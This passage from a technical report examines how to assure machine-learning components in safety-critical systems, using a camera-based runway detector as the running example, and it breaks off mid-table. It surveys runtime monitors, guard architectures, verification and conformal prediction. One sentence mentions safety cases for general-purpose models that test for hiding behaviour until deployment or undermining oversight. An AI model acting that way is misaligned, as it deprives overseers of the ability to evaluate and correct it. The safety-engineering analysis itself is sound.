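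Suppose a supplier offers a camera check that has run for 50,000 hours on another aircraft. An assessor would ask whether that aircraft used the same version in similar conditions, whether its crews reported every failure, and whether 50,000 hours is enough. Adelard generalises these questions into three principles, relevance, integrity and sufficiency, and proposes applying them to training and test data. For the runway detector, relevant images come from a similar camera on similar approaches. Integrity requires correct labels, no missing features and protection against tampering. Sufficiency requires enough images across all the conditions in which the detector should work. Developers would make each principle a claim in the assurance case and break it into narrower claims.

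This comparison is useful for organising the data checks described earlier, but it sets no thresholds, and Adelard recommends more research on how to apply it. It also works better for test data than for training data, because a service record shows how a finished component behaved, while a relevant, correct and sufficient training set shows only that the network had good examples to learn from.

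Even conventional systems often have limited service records. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) reports that the reliability of digital controls remains hard to quantify, partly because there is little operating experience and analysts do not classify failures consistently.

Engineers can predict further ahead from a short record of failure-free operation if they already have good reason to trust the software. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system runs for n hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is about 50%. If an assessor is already 95% confident that the system has no faults, the same record supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about another 10n hours.

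A simplified calculation shows why. Let c be the assessor's prior confidence that the software has no faults, and suppose that any faults it does have would cause x failures on average in n hours. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another 10n hours without one is

[c + (1 − c) · e^(−11x)] / [c + (1 − c) · e^(−x)].

If c is 95%, the result is at least 96%, whatever the value of x. If c is 50%, it can be as low as 60%. If c is zero, the formula reduces to e^(−10x), which can be close to zero.

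Most of the confidence therefore comes from c, which engineers base on an examination of the design and the code. For the runway detector, c is effectively zero because everyone expects it to get some images wrong.

The same applies to a method that Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. An aircraft type may fly a billion hours over its lifetime but only 100,000 in its first year. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing can justify the first year, and each year without a failure helps to justify the next. The estimated risk is higher for early passengers than for later ones, but the assessor has already judged it tolerable. The vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman, whom Bloomfield and Rushby cite, criticises bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bootstrapping a learned component without a good argument for prior confidence would rely on only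 those two things.

### Output limits, monitors and safe states

If engineers can't show that a component is reliable, they can restrict what it can do. Adelard's example is an AI system that adjusts control settings within a fixed range. If every combination of settings in that range is safe, an assessor doesn't need to know how the AI chooses between them. Adelard points out that a random number generator would be equally safe under the same limits, so the developers still have to show that the AI is worth having.

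Output limits do little to make the runway detector safe. The safe answer depends on where the aircraft is, so no fixed range contains only safe answers. Conventional software can reject a position ten kilometres from the airport, but a position 100 metres too high may be plausible and still lead the pilot to land short.

A monitor, a separate part that checks a component's inputs or outputs, can take more information into account. Adelard distinguishes monitors by what they check:

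| Type | What it checks | Example for the runway detector | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment monitor | Whether the inputs are within the operational design domain (ODD) | Is the image bright enough? | Average brightness can be normal while glare hides the runway |
| Health monitor | The component's internal state | Does the network report low confidence? | The signal comes from the component under suspicion |
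| Behaviour monitor | The outputs | Has the calculated position suddenly jumped? | A steady error causes no jump |

An ODD may contain conditions that no simple program can recognise in an image, so developers may have to narrow it to conditions that they can measure. (Some monitors are themselves learned, which raises further questions.)

A monitor also needs a safe state to switch the system to. A train can usually stop. The landing aid can blank its display, and the pilot can break off the landing and climb away (a go-around). This works less well near the ground. An aircraft flying at 40 metres a second on a three-degree descent reaches the ground in less than half a minute from a height of 60 metres. If the system were steering the aircraft through an autopilot, a person or another system would also have to take over the controls.

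In conventional designs, a simpler backup system often takes over. Adelard thinks this is unlikely to be possible for AI, since developers usually choose AI when they have no conventional solution. The backup is therefore likely to be a human operator, who has to notice the problem, understand the situation and act in time.

### Placing confidence in the surrounding system

Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers cannot feasibly understand machine learning as well as conventional assurance requires. They therefore want the whole system's safety to depend as little as possible on the learned part. Simpler components, which engineers can design and check by conventional methods, should guard the learned part.

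They take nuclear power as a model. A control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system intervenes and keeps it running. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

The same idea works well for a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed area. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Neither requires an explanation of why the AI was steering towards the boundary. The argument holds even if the AI is often wrong, provided that both conventional systems are reliable.

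It is harder to apply when the guard has to understand the surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements for systems such as self-driving cars, including these:

| Arrangement | Can conventional methods assure it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and learned driving | No | Everything depends on the learned parts |
| The same, with a simple guard that has its own view of the surroundings | Yes | The guard doesn't depend on the learned parts, but may act too often or too abruptly |
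| Learned perception and driving, with a checker that relies on the same perception | No | A pedestrian whom the perception misses is also missing for the checker |
| Both the simple guard and the checker | Yes | The guard provides the assurance, and the checker reduces how often it must act |

A simple guard for a car might use radar to brake for any object in its path, without needing to identify it. This could have helped in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle in Arizona. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unidentified object, and never correctly predicted her path.

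The same guard would also brake hard for an empty cardboard box. Forward collisions are not the only hazard, and braking is not always the right response. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard with better perception could act earlier and more gently, but it would probably need machine learning, which engineers would then also have to assure.

The landing aid has its own version of the problem. Suppose the detector reports a parallel taxiway as the runway on one approach in 1,000. A taxiway 150 metres to the side is easy to rule out with satellite navigation. But if satellite navigation is unavailable on one approach in 1,000, as in the earlier example, and the two problems are unrelated, the mistake goes unnoticed on

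10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

of approaches. The limit for a wrong location was 10⁻⁷. The system could blank its display whenever it can't make the check, but the aircraft would then lose the camera's help exactly when satellite navigation fails, which is when it needs it most.

Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track. They also suggest using different guards in different conditions, such as radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, and longer-range cameras and speed control on a motorway. Another conventional system then has to recognise which conditions apply, but that may be much easier than driving.

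Their approach is convincing wherever a simple guard can recognise danger. Elsewhere, the learned component still needs assessment, which they acknowledge by describing a spectrum between trusting only the guards and trusting the AI.

### Two channels and their common failures

If no simple component can check a detector's output, developers might use a second detector. Conventional systems often use this kind of redundancy, but its benefit depends on how often both components fail together.

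Take two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together on

0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶

of demands, or once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flooded cable duct. The shared cause contributes 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴. The other failures coincide on (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0081 × 10⁻⁴ of demands. The total is

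1.0081 × 10⁻⁴,

or about once in 10,000. The common cause makes the pair a hundred times less reliable, and a third channel with the same weakness would barely help.

Networks trained on similar data have many possible common causes of failure. If both training sets lack worn runways, both networks may miss them. If the annotators of both sets followed the same instructions to mark the wrong threshold, both networks will mark it too. Two teams may also have started from the same pre-trained model without knowing its flaws.

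Failures can coincide even without a shared mistake, because some images are hard for any network. Suppose the sun is low on 1% of approaches. On those approaches, each of two detectors has a 10% chance of missing the runway, and neither ever misses it otherwise. Each detector fails on one approach in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses in low sun are independent of each other, both fail on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

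of approaches. That is again a hundred times the rate that an engineer would get by multiplying the two averages.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a combination of different perception systems is generally more reliable than its individual members, but they object that nobody can establish how much more reliable it is in a particular case. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands are only "simplistically" equivalent to one that fails once in 100 million, because some situations are hard for every system. In a 2023 accident in San Francisco, for example, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi. Developers who never thought of such a case would have left it out of every training set.

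Measuring how independently two channels fail doesn't reduce the testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of one channel's failures are shared with the other, engineers would have to observe about 3,000 failures of the first channel without the second failing at the same time. If the first channel fails once in 1,000 demands, this takes about three million demands. Testing the pair directly to show that it fails less than once in a million demands takes the same number.

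The conventional remedy is to make the channels as different as possible. ONR, the nuclear regulator, advises in its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), that when different safety systems perform a function of the highest category and one is computer-based, another should not use a computer. Using satellite navigation as the landing aid's other channel, as in the earlier example, would not follow this advice because it also uses computers.

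ONR also warns inspectors about claims that combine small contributions from several low-integrity computer systems. If three systems each failed on 30% of demands, and their failures were independent, all three would fail together on 2.7% of demands. ONR generally accepts a claimed failure rate no lower than about 10% for such systems combined, because it is hard to determine how often their software might fail for a common reason. This caution seems at least as appropriate for several networks that check each other.

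### Production excellence and independent checks

The first part of a British nuclear case is evidence that the system was developed well, which ONR calls "production excellence". Developers must follow current technical standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system must verify and validate it before it is installed.

The second part consists of independent confidence-building measures. A team independent of the supplier checks the finished software, preferably with different methods, and also checks the design process and the test programme. If the team finds a significant number of faults, the quality of the development is also in doubt. Developers must compensate for any weakness they know of in their process and justify the remedy.

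The first part assumes that engineers know which practices prevent faults. Adelard finds this hard to establish for AI, because development is experimental and any description of good practice may soon be outdated. The second part assumes that outsiders can examine the product in depth. Outsiders can still use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to prove that the program running the network will never crash. This proof doesn't show whether the network finds runways, and Adelard expects them to rely mostly on tests for that.

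Independent testing may be more useful for a learned component than for ordinary software. An outside team can fly to different airports, calculate labels from its own surveys and look for conditions that the developers overlooked. It could then find mistakes that appear in both the developers' training data and their test data. But it would still need to run the many trials required to show that the failure rate is low.

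ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best reliability that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system, even a conventional one. If the justification is not strong enough, inspectors should generally accept a claim of no better than about three failures in ten demands. Both parts of the justification are weaker for a learned component, so its developers probably cannot claim higher reliability than developers of conventional software can.

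The Regulator Task Force states that its common positions still apply to machine learning. That is plausible for rules about planning, version control and independence, but developers will need a substitute where a rule relies on reading the code. ONR reproduces one rule from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association that carries over unchanged. It requires developers to provide a different means of protection if they can't demonstrate a computer system's integrity with high confidence.

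### Assurance cases

Standards bodies could extend their lists of required techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL) to cover AI, but Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, see two obstacles. The existing lists set no required level of effectiveness, so nobody can show that a new technique for AI is as effective as the listed ones. Using the SIL failure rates to measure effectiveness would not help much either, because typical classification models in 2022 had failure rates far above the strictest SIL limits.

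Adler and Klaes propose an assurance case instead, in which developers argue that the measures they chose are sufficient for their particular system. The developers also have to state the assumptions behind the argument. For example, an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine works only if their body heat is visible through their clothes. The camera's supplier can't guarantee this, so it becomes a condition in the machine's own assurance case, and the factory may have to restrict what people wear.

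Assurance cases can accommodate AI more easily than fixed lists can, because their structure doesn't assume any particular technology. The argument still has to rest on evidence, and neat diagrams can hide weak evidence. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases (assurance cases about safety) back to the British nuclear industry in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other British industries adopted them after their own disasters. But the review that followed the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 warned that safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that industries have adopted the method because it seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

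Their own proposal, from the University of York, is a template for AI safety cases. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument balances safety against other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, integrates social and technical claims, and is grounded in established safety practice. It has several levels:

- The ethical argument claims that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed.
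- The system argument claims that the whole system is safe enough, both within its intended operating conditions and outside them. It starts from hazards and derives safety requirements.
- The model argument claims that the trained model meets its share of those requirements, and includes evidence about the data, training and tests. General-purpose models have a separate version.

One of their examples is a satellite with a neural network that looks for wildfires. The first hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures, locate each to within 200 metres and raise the alarm within three hours of the fire starting. The second is that a false alarm sends firefighters to the wrong place, so the system may raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. The origin of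 the false-alarm limit is clear. For the other limits, the template calls for a separate argument that the requirements are sufficient, which an assessor should read closely.

In the ethical argument for the landing aid, the developers would have to explain why it is acceptable for people who live under the approach path to share the risk of a crash, even though they may never fly. A hazard analysis might not raise this question.

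The York template differs from Bloomfield and Rushby's approach mainly in treating evidence about the trained model as one of the supports of the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to give that evidence as little weight as possible. In practice, the approaches overlap, because Habli and colleagues also recommend monitors and backups, partly because these can make the requirements on the model less demanding. They also face the same obstacle, since a monitor usually has no correct answer to compare with an image classifier's output. The York template is more helpful for deciding what a safety case should cover, and Bloomfield and Rushby's approach for deciding how much the evidence about a model can support.

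Habli and colleagues note that preliminary templates and example safety cases have also started to appear for general-purpose AI models. They focus on specific capabilities, such as a model's ability to hide its behaviour until deployment or to undermine oversight. These cases are not tied to a particular use, whereas the York template would connect them to the hazards of the system that contains the model.

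## Which AI techniques already give checkable properties?

A safety case for the landing system needs evidence about the trained network, and most of the evidence described so far comes from tests on a sample of images. Several techniques can also support claims about untested images. Some of these claims are proved, while others are probabilities that depend on assumptions about the data. None of the techniques establishes that the stated property is the one safety requires.

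### Proving a property of a trained network

Network verification starts from a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. A program then tries either to find an input in the set that breaks the condition or to prove that none exists, which testing a sample of inputs cannot do. For ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system described earlier, one property is that the networks must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

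Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units arranged in six layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If we fix which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any program to check one by one.

Most current tools calculate bounds instead. Take a tiny network that computes

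y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound on y is 2, which proves nothing. The tool then splits the range at x = 0. In each half one of the terms is always zero, so y is at most 1 and the property holds. Larger networks need many such splits, and each one can double the remaining work.

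*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes Reluplex, a program from 2017, as the first solver of its type designed for deep neural networks. Reluplex's developers used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. Some checks took seconds, while others took days or never finished. These checks are now a standard exercise in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the latest results, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

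The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois. It had these results on some of the other tasks:

| Network | Property | Proved | Violated | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator of an aircraft component's remaining life, up to 262,000 weights | Limits on how the estimate responds to sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Controller for a taxiing aircraft, 203,000 weights | Output stays close to a simple formula | 59 | 1 | 0 |
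| Small object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | Still finds the object after slight pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million weights | Same answer after slight pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers, up to 1.8 million weights | Same answer after slight pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

In 2025 the National Academies judged from the 2023 competition that verification was orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use, and gave VGG16 as an example of a network that was hard to verify. The 2026 result shows clear progress, but it covers only 18 properties, some of which allow just one pixel to change. The difficulty of verification depends on how much the inputs may vary as well as on the size of the network.

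The permitted variation is often far smaller than any variation that matters in flight. In one set of competition tasks, a camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, while a landing aircraft moves about four metres between two images. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties in that set.

Changes in weather are harder still, because no simple limit on pixel values describes them. The National Academies suggest training a second network to generate such changes and then verifying the two networks together. The taxiing controller in the table was verified this way. An image generator turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variation in the surroundings, into pictures. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but it doesn't show that a real camera produces similar ones.

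*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) comes closer to the runway detector. Its method calculates a set of aircraft positions and orientations meant to contain the true one. In simulated landings with a 200 × 200 pixel camera, the set did so in all 100 sampled cases. The method was less precise at long range, where different positions produce nearly identical images.

When a tool finds a counterexample, engineers still have to decide whether the network is wrong or whether the property was unreasonable to expect. For example, the 2026 competition included 50 new checks of whether ACAS Xu networks respond to an input in only one direction, and the leading tools found a violation in every case.

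### Can an assessor trust the verifier?

Verification tools are software and can contain faults. On 200 tasks involving vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the next best tool reported 123. The designers of these tasks had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a wrongly reported proof could go unnoticed. On other tasks, the organisers counted ten results from ACT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They also counted one such result from α,β-CROWN, on tasks with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

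The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such results in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. An assessor who can't rely on a tool's history needs another way to check its answers. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope to eventually require tools to output each proof in a form a separate program can check.

Many verification methods treat the network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but a computer rounds at every step. A property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic could fail on the aircraft's processor, so developers need to prove it with enough margin to cover the rounding error or use a method that accounts for rounding.

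### Building a property into the network

Developers can train a network in a way that makes later proofs about it easier. Ordinary training lowers the network's error on each training image. Certified training also calculates bounds on the network's output for all slightly altered versions of the image, and lowers the worst error those bounds allow.

The drawback is lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. In the table, "certified" means that the answer is right and a tool has proved it stays right under every permitted change. Brightness is measured on a scale of 255 steps.

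| Largest change to each pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Checks unfinished after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps (0.8%) | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 steps (0.8%) | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 steps (3.1%) | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 steps (3.1%) | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The wide network classifies slightly more images correctly at the two-step limit but has a lower certified accuracy, partly because the tool timed out more often. A developer choosing between the two networks by ordinary accuracy would pick the one that is harder to verify.

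Another approach limits the sensitivity of the network through its design. The limit has the form

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the size of the change to the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If no layer enlarges a change, the whole network can't enlarge it either, so L is at most 1. Ten layers that each double a change could enlarge it 1,024 times.

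Suppose the network that locates the runway's corners receives 200 × 200 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 is a change of size 0.01 × √40,000 = 2. If L is 0.5, no such change can move a predicted coordinate by more than one pixel. This holds for every image, and nobody has to run a verifier.

The same limit can prevent correct answers. Suppose a distant runway, 28 pixels tall in the image, shifts sideways by one pixel. About 56 pixels along its two edges change. If each changes by 0.3, the size of the change is about 2.2, and the network's answer can move by up to 1.1 pixels, which is enough to follow the runway. In haze, each might change by only 0.05, so the answer can move by at most 0.2 pixels, although the runway has moved by one. The developers would have to raise L or remove haze from the operational design domain (ODD).

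Rules about order are cheaper to build in. In the diabetes example described earlier, separate models often predicted a lower risk for a longer period. A single model can avoid this by predicting how much risk each year adds, with a final step that never allows a negative number:

ten-year risk = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀, with every r ≥ 0.

The five-year risk is the sum of the first five terms, so it can never be larger. (The developers also have to keep the total below 100%.)

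A few lines of code after the network can similarly enforce a logical rule, such as that a traffic light is never both red and green, by deleting whichever label has the lower score. The rule then holds for every image, but the code may delete the wrong label. If the light is red and the network scores green at 0.9 and red at 0.8, the code deletes red and leaves green, which is consistent but dangerous. For a safety function, it may be better to report the contradiction.

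### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to a trained model's answers. It requires calibration cases, which are labelled examples held out from training. Each case gets a score for how wrong the model's answer was. For the runway detector, the score could be the distance in pixels between a predicted corner and the true one.

To choose the margin, the developers sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

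k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up,

where ε is the miss rate they will tolerate. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses this rule to decide when to alert during test flights. With 999 calibration cases and a 99% target, k = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest score is four pixels, the system draws a circle with a radius of four pixels around each predicted corner. The true corner will lie inside with a probability of at least 99%.

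This follows from a counting argument. Adding the next image's score to the 999 existing scores makes 1,000. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, and their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. The score falls within the margin if its rank is 990 or lower, which has probability 990/1,000. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so the method applies to networks of any size, although a poor network gets a wide margin.

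The 99% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over images. With one set of 999 independent cases, the long-run miss rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. An assessor who needs high confidence that the rate is below 1% therefore needs a wider margin or more cases.

It is also an average over all kinds of image. Suppose the sun is low in 1% of images, and the four-pixel circle misses the corner in 90% of those but in only 0.1% of the rest. The overall miss rate is about 1%, so the guarantee holds, even though the margin is nearly useless to a pilot landing into the sun. If the operator changes its timetable and the sun is now low in 20% of images, the miss rate becomes

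0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 90% ≈ 18%.

The network and the margin are unchanged, but the guarantee has failed because the new images no longer come from the same mix as the calibration cases.

Developers can calibrate each condition separately, which gives low sun its own, wider margin. Someone first has to identify low sun as a condition that matters and then collect enough examples of it. A 99% target needs at least 99 cases per condition, because with fewer, the score needed to set the margin lies beyond the largest one collected. A target of one miss in 10,000 needs at least 9,999. As in testing, images from the same approach can't count as separate cases.

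*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to two detectors that draw a box around the runway. A later stage crops the image to this box and looks for the runway's corners, so a box that cuts off part of the runway can spoil the position estimate. The researchers calculated a margin for each side of the box, aiming to contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time. They divided the remaining 30% equally among the four sides, which allowed each a miss rate of 7.5%.

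The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, depending on the detector and the type of margin. Each side moved outwards by 7 to 12 pixels on average. The researchers also used a version of average precision that counts a box only if it contains the entire runway. The original detectors scored about 1 out of 100 on this version, and the enlarged boxes scored 53 to 57. The original detectors had scored 97 and 98 on the usual measure, which therefore did not reveal a defect that matters to the next stage.

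A 70% target is far below what a landing system needs. With a 99% target, each side of a box could miss in only 0.25% of cases, so the boxes would have to be larger, which leaves less detail for the stage that finds the corners. The coverage figure also applies only to boxes that the researchers could match to a runway, and the method can't correct for a runway the detector fails to report, because there is no box to enlarge.

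Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on calibration data that match the conditions of use. They mention variants that remain valid under limited changes to the image, and some of these variants use networks with built-in sensitivity limits. Someone must still specify how large the change may be.

### Error bounds that allow for faults

Aviation already has a standard form for an error bound. Satellite navigation receivers calculate a protection level, a limit on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if a fault has gone undetected. If the protection level exceeds the largest error that is safe for the current manoeuvre, the system signals that it is unavailable and the crew uses another instrument. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin et al., 2026) points out that conformal margins and verified bounds do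 not usually take this form, because they don't divide the permitted risk among specific faults.

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues adapt the satellite technique to runway images. The four runway corners give eight coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves two more measurements than needed. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and compares these points with the network's predictions. A large mismatch means that at least one predicted corner is probably wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) had already used such a check to reject faulty outputs, and Beyer Bruvik and colleagues add the bound on the errors the check misses.

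Some faults cause no mismatch, because they move the corners exactly as a different aircraft position would. If every fault were possible, the protection level would be infinite. Engineers therefore have to list the faults they consider possible and give each a probability. If they list only faults that misplace a single corner, the protection level doesn't cover a labelling mistake that moves both near corners to the start of the pavement.

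The calculation also depends on data. It assumes that the network's ordinary errors follow a bell curve, whose width the network estimates for each corner. If the network underestimates its errors in low sun, the protection level will be too small in those conditions. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues demonstrate the method on one runway example, which shows how the protection level behaves but not how often errors from real faults would exceed it.

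### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Monitors for unfamiliar inputs try to recognise when a network is likely to fail. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors on a runway detector trained with LARD, the dataset of landing images described earlier. They chose one simple method for each type:

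- The ODD monitor uses other sensors to check whether the aircraft is inside the permitted landing cone.
- The data monitor measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are). It rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model monitor looks at values inside the network just before its output. It rejects an answer if these fall outside the ranges that the researchers recorded for correct detections in training.

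The researchers tested them on 2,212 artificial images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen. They required the predicted and true boxes to overlap by at least 70%, instead of the 50% used for LARD 2.0. By this standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of images. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how often the detector was wrong on the images that the monitors accepted.

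| Monitors in use | Wrong answers accepted, share of all images | Right answers rejected, share of all images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD monitor | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Data monitor | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model monitor | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the detector's errors, but they also rejected so many correct answers that the answers they accepted were only slightly more reliable than the detector's answers without the monitors. The detector was wrong on about 21% of the images the data monitor rejected, which is little better than rejecting images at random. The model monitor was more selective, and the detector was wrong on about 38% of the images that monitor rejected.

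This is a harsh way to judge the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the landing cone whether or not the detector gets them right. The test set contained such images. Only about 64% of the LARD training images were inside the cone, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

A second experiment used test images damaged by fog, noise, blur and changes in brightness. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the data monitor rejected every image. But it also rejected nearly every image with the weakest noise, even though the detector was right on 68% of them. With a moderate frosted blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the data monitor missed most of these errors. The monitor responds to changes in the four measured properties, which don't reliably show whether the network will be wrong.

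Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good answers for safety-critical use. Monitors could do better than these figures, because better methods exist and a real system could combine several images before rejecting anything. The figures still show that an assessor should ask for both the error rate on accepted inputs and the share of inputs rejected, measured in realistic conditions, since a monitor that catches half of all errors may still be of little use.

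### Models simple enough to read

If a model is small enough, a reviewer can check its rules directly. Suppose developers train a decision tree to decide whether the landing system should show its guidance. The tree uses at most three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the calculated position has jumped by more than 50 metres. It has at most eight outcomes, so an engineer can trace each one and compare it with the hazard analysis. Not every decision tree is this readable, because one with 20 levels of questions can have more than a million outcomes.

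The reviewer also has to understand what the inputs mean. A tree that worked directly on a camera image might test whether a particular pixel is brighter than 0.4. An engineer could follow every step without learning whether the tree recognises runways. Readable models are therefore more useful after the perception stage, where the inputs are distances, speeds and angles.

A model that is easy to read can still work poorly. Dario and colleagues' data monitor consists of little more than upper and lower limits on four measurements, so anyone can see why it rejected an image, but it took a test to show how little the monitor helped.

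A reviewer of a large network would need to know what its units respond to. Dario and colleagues consider rules about individual units' values uninformative for system safety, because these values have no clear meaning to an engineer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the values mean. Suppose they found a unit in the runway detector that responds to white edge lines. Developers could switch it off and measure how many runways the detector then misses. If it missed many, they could add a requirement to detect runways with worn paint and collect images of such runways.

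Interpretability would then help find properties that nobody had thought to write down, which the other techniques can't do. It would be weaker as proof, because a unit that responds to edge lines in every image the researchers examined might respond to something else in a rare one. Knowing what each unit does also doesn't establish how often the whole network is wrong.

### Storing the network's mistakes in a table

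Christensen and colleagues use the term "safety net" for a network combined with a table of the cases it gets wrong. It suits functions for which engineers already have the right answer to every input on a grid. Developers train the network to imitate these answers, run it on every grid point and store the correct answer for each point it gets wrong. In operation, the software looks in the table first and uses the network only if the table has no entry for the input.

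Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems:

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | About 2.2 million | About 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

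After the corrections, the combined system gives the correct advice at every grid point. The developers trained and tested on the same data, which is normally a serious mistake but is reasonable here because the grid contains every input on which the software will ever run the network. Checking the whole grid also gives a direct count of the errors, which replaces the generalisation bounds that EASA asks for.

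The guarantee does not cover whether the nearest grid point is close enough to the actual situation. The aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point, so the software rounds to the nearest one. The horizontal system has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are nine degrees apart, and rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an aircraft six kilometres away, that is about 470 metres to one side. The original systems reduce this problem by interpolating between grid points.

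An earlier version of the design, from 2021, covered the inputs between points. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check what advice the network could give anywhere in each box. They put every box that failed the check into the table. That guarantee is stronger, but they obtained it only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

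The memory saving is smaller than the reported figure suggests. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the table of at least 4 GiB that the full collision-avoidance system needs, and report a reduction of almost a thousandfold for the horizontal system. But their simplified systems cover a much smaller range of situations. A table storing only the correct advice for each of their own grid points, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Each safety net is larger than the corresponding table. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical net to about 20 MiB, a modest saving over the 35 MiB table. They describe the work as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for a certified product.

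A safety net does not help with the runway detector's images, because nobody has a table of the right answers. Even at 200 × 200 pixels with 256 brightness levels, there are about 10⁹⁶³³⁰ possible images.

### How the techniques compare

| Technique | What it establishes | What people must supply | Largest example above | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network verification | A property holds for every input in a stated set | The property and the set | 138 million weights, 18 properties | Behaviour outside the set |
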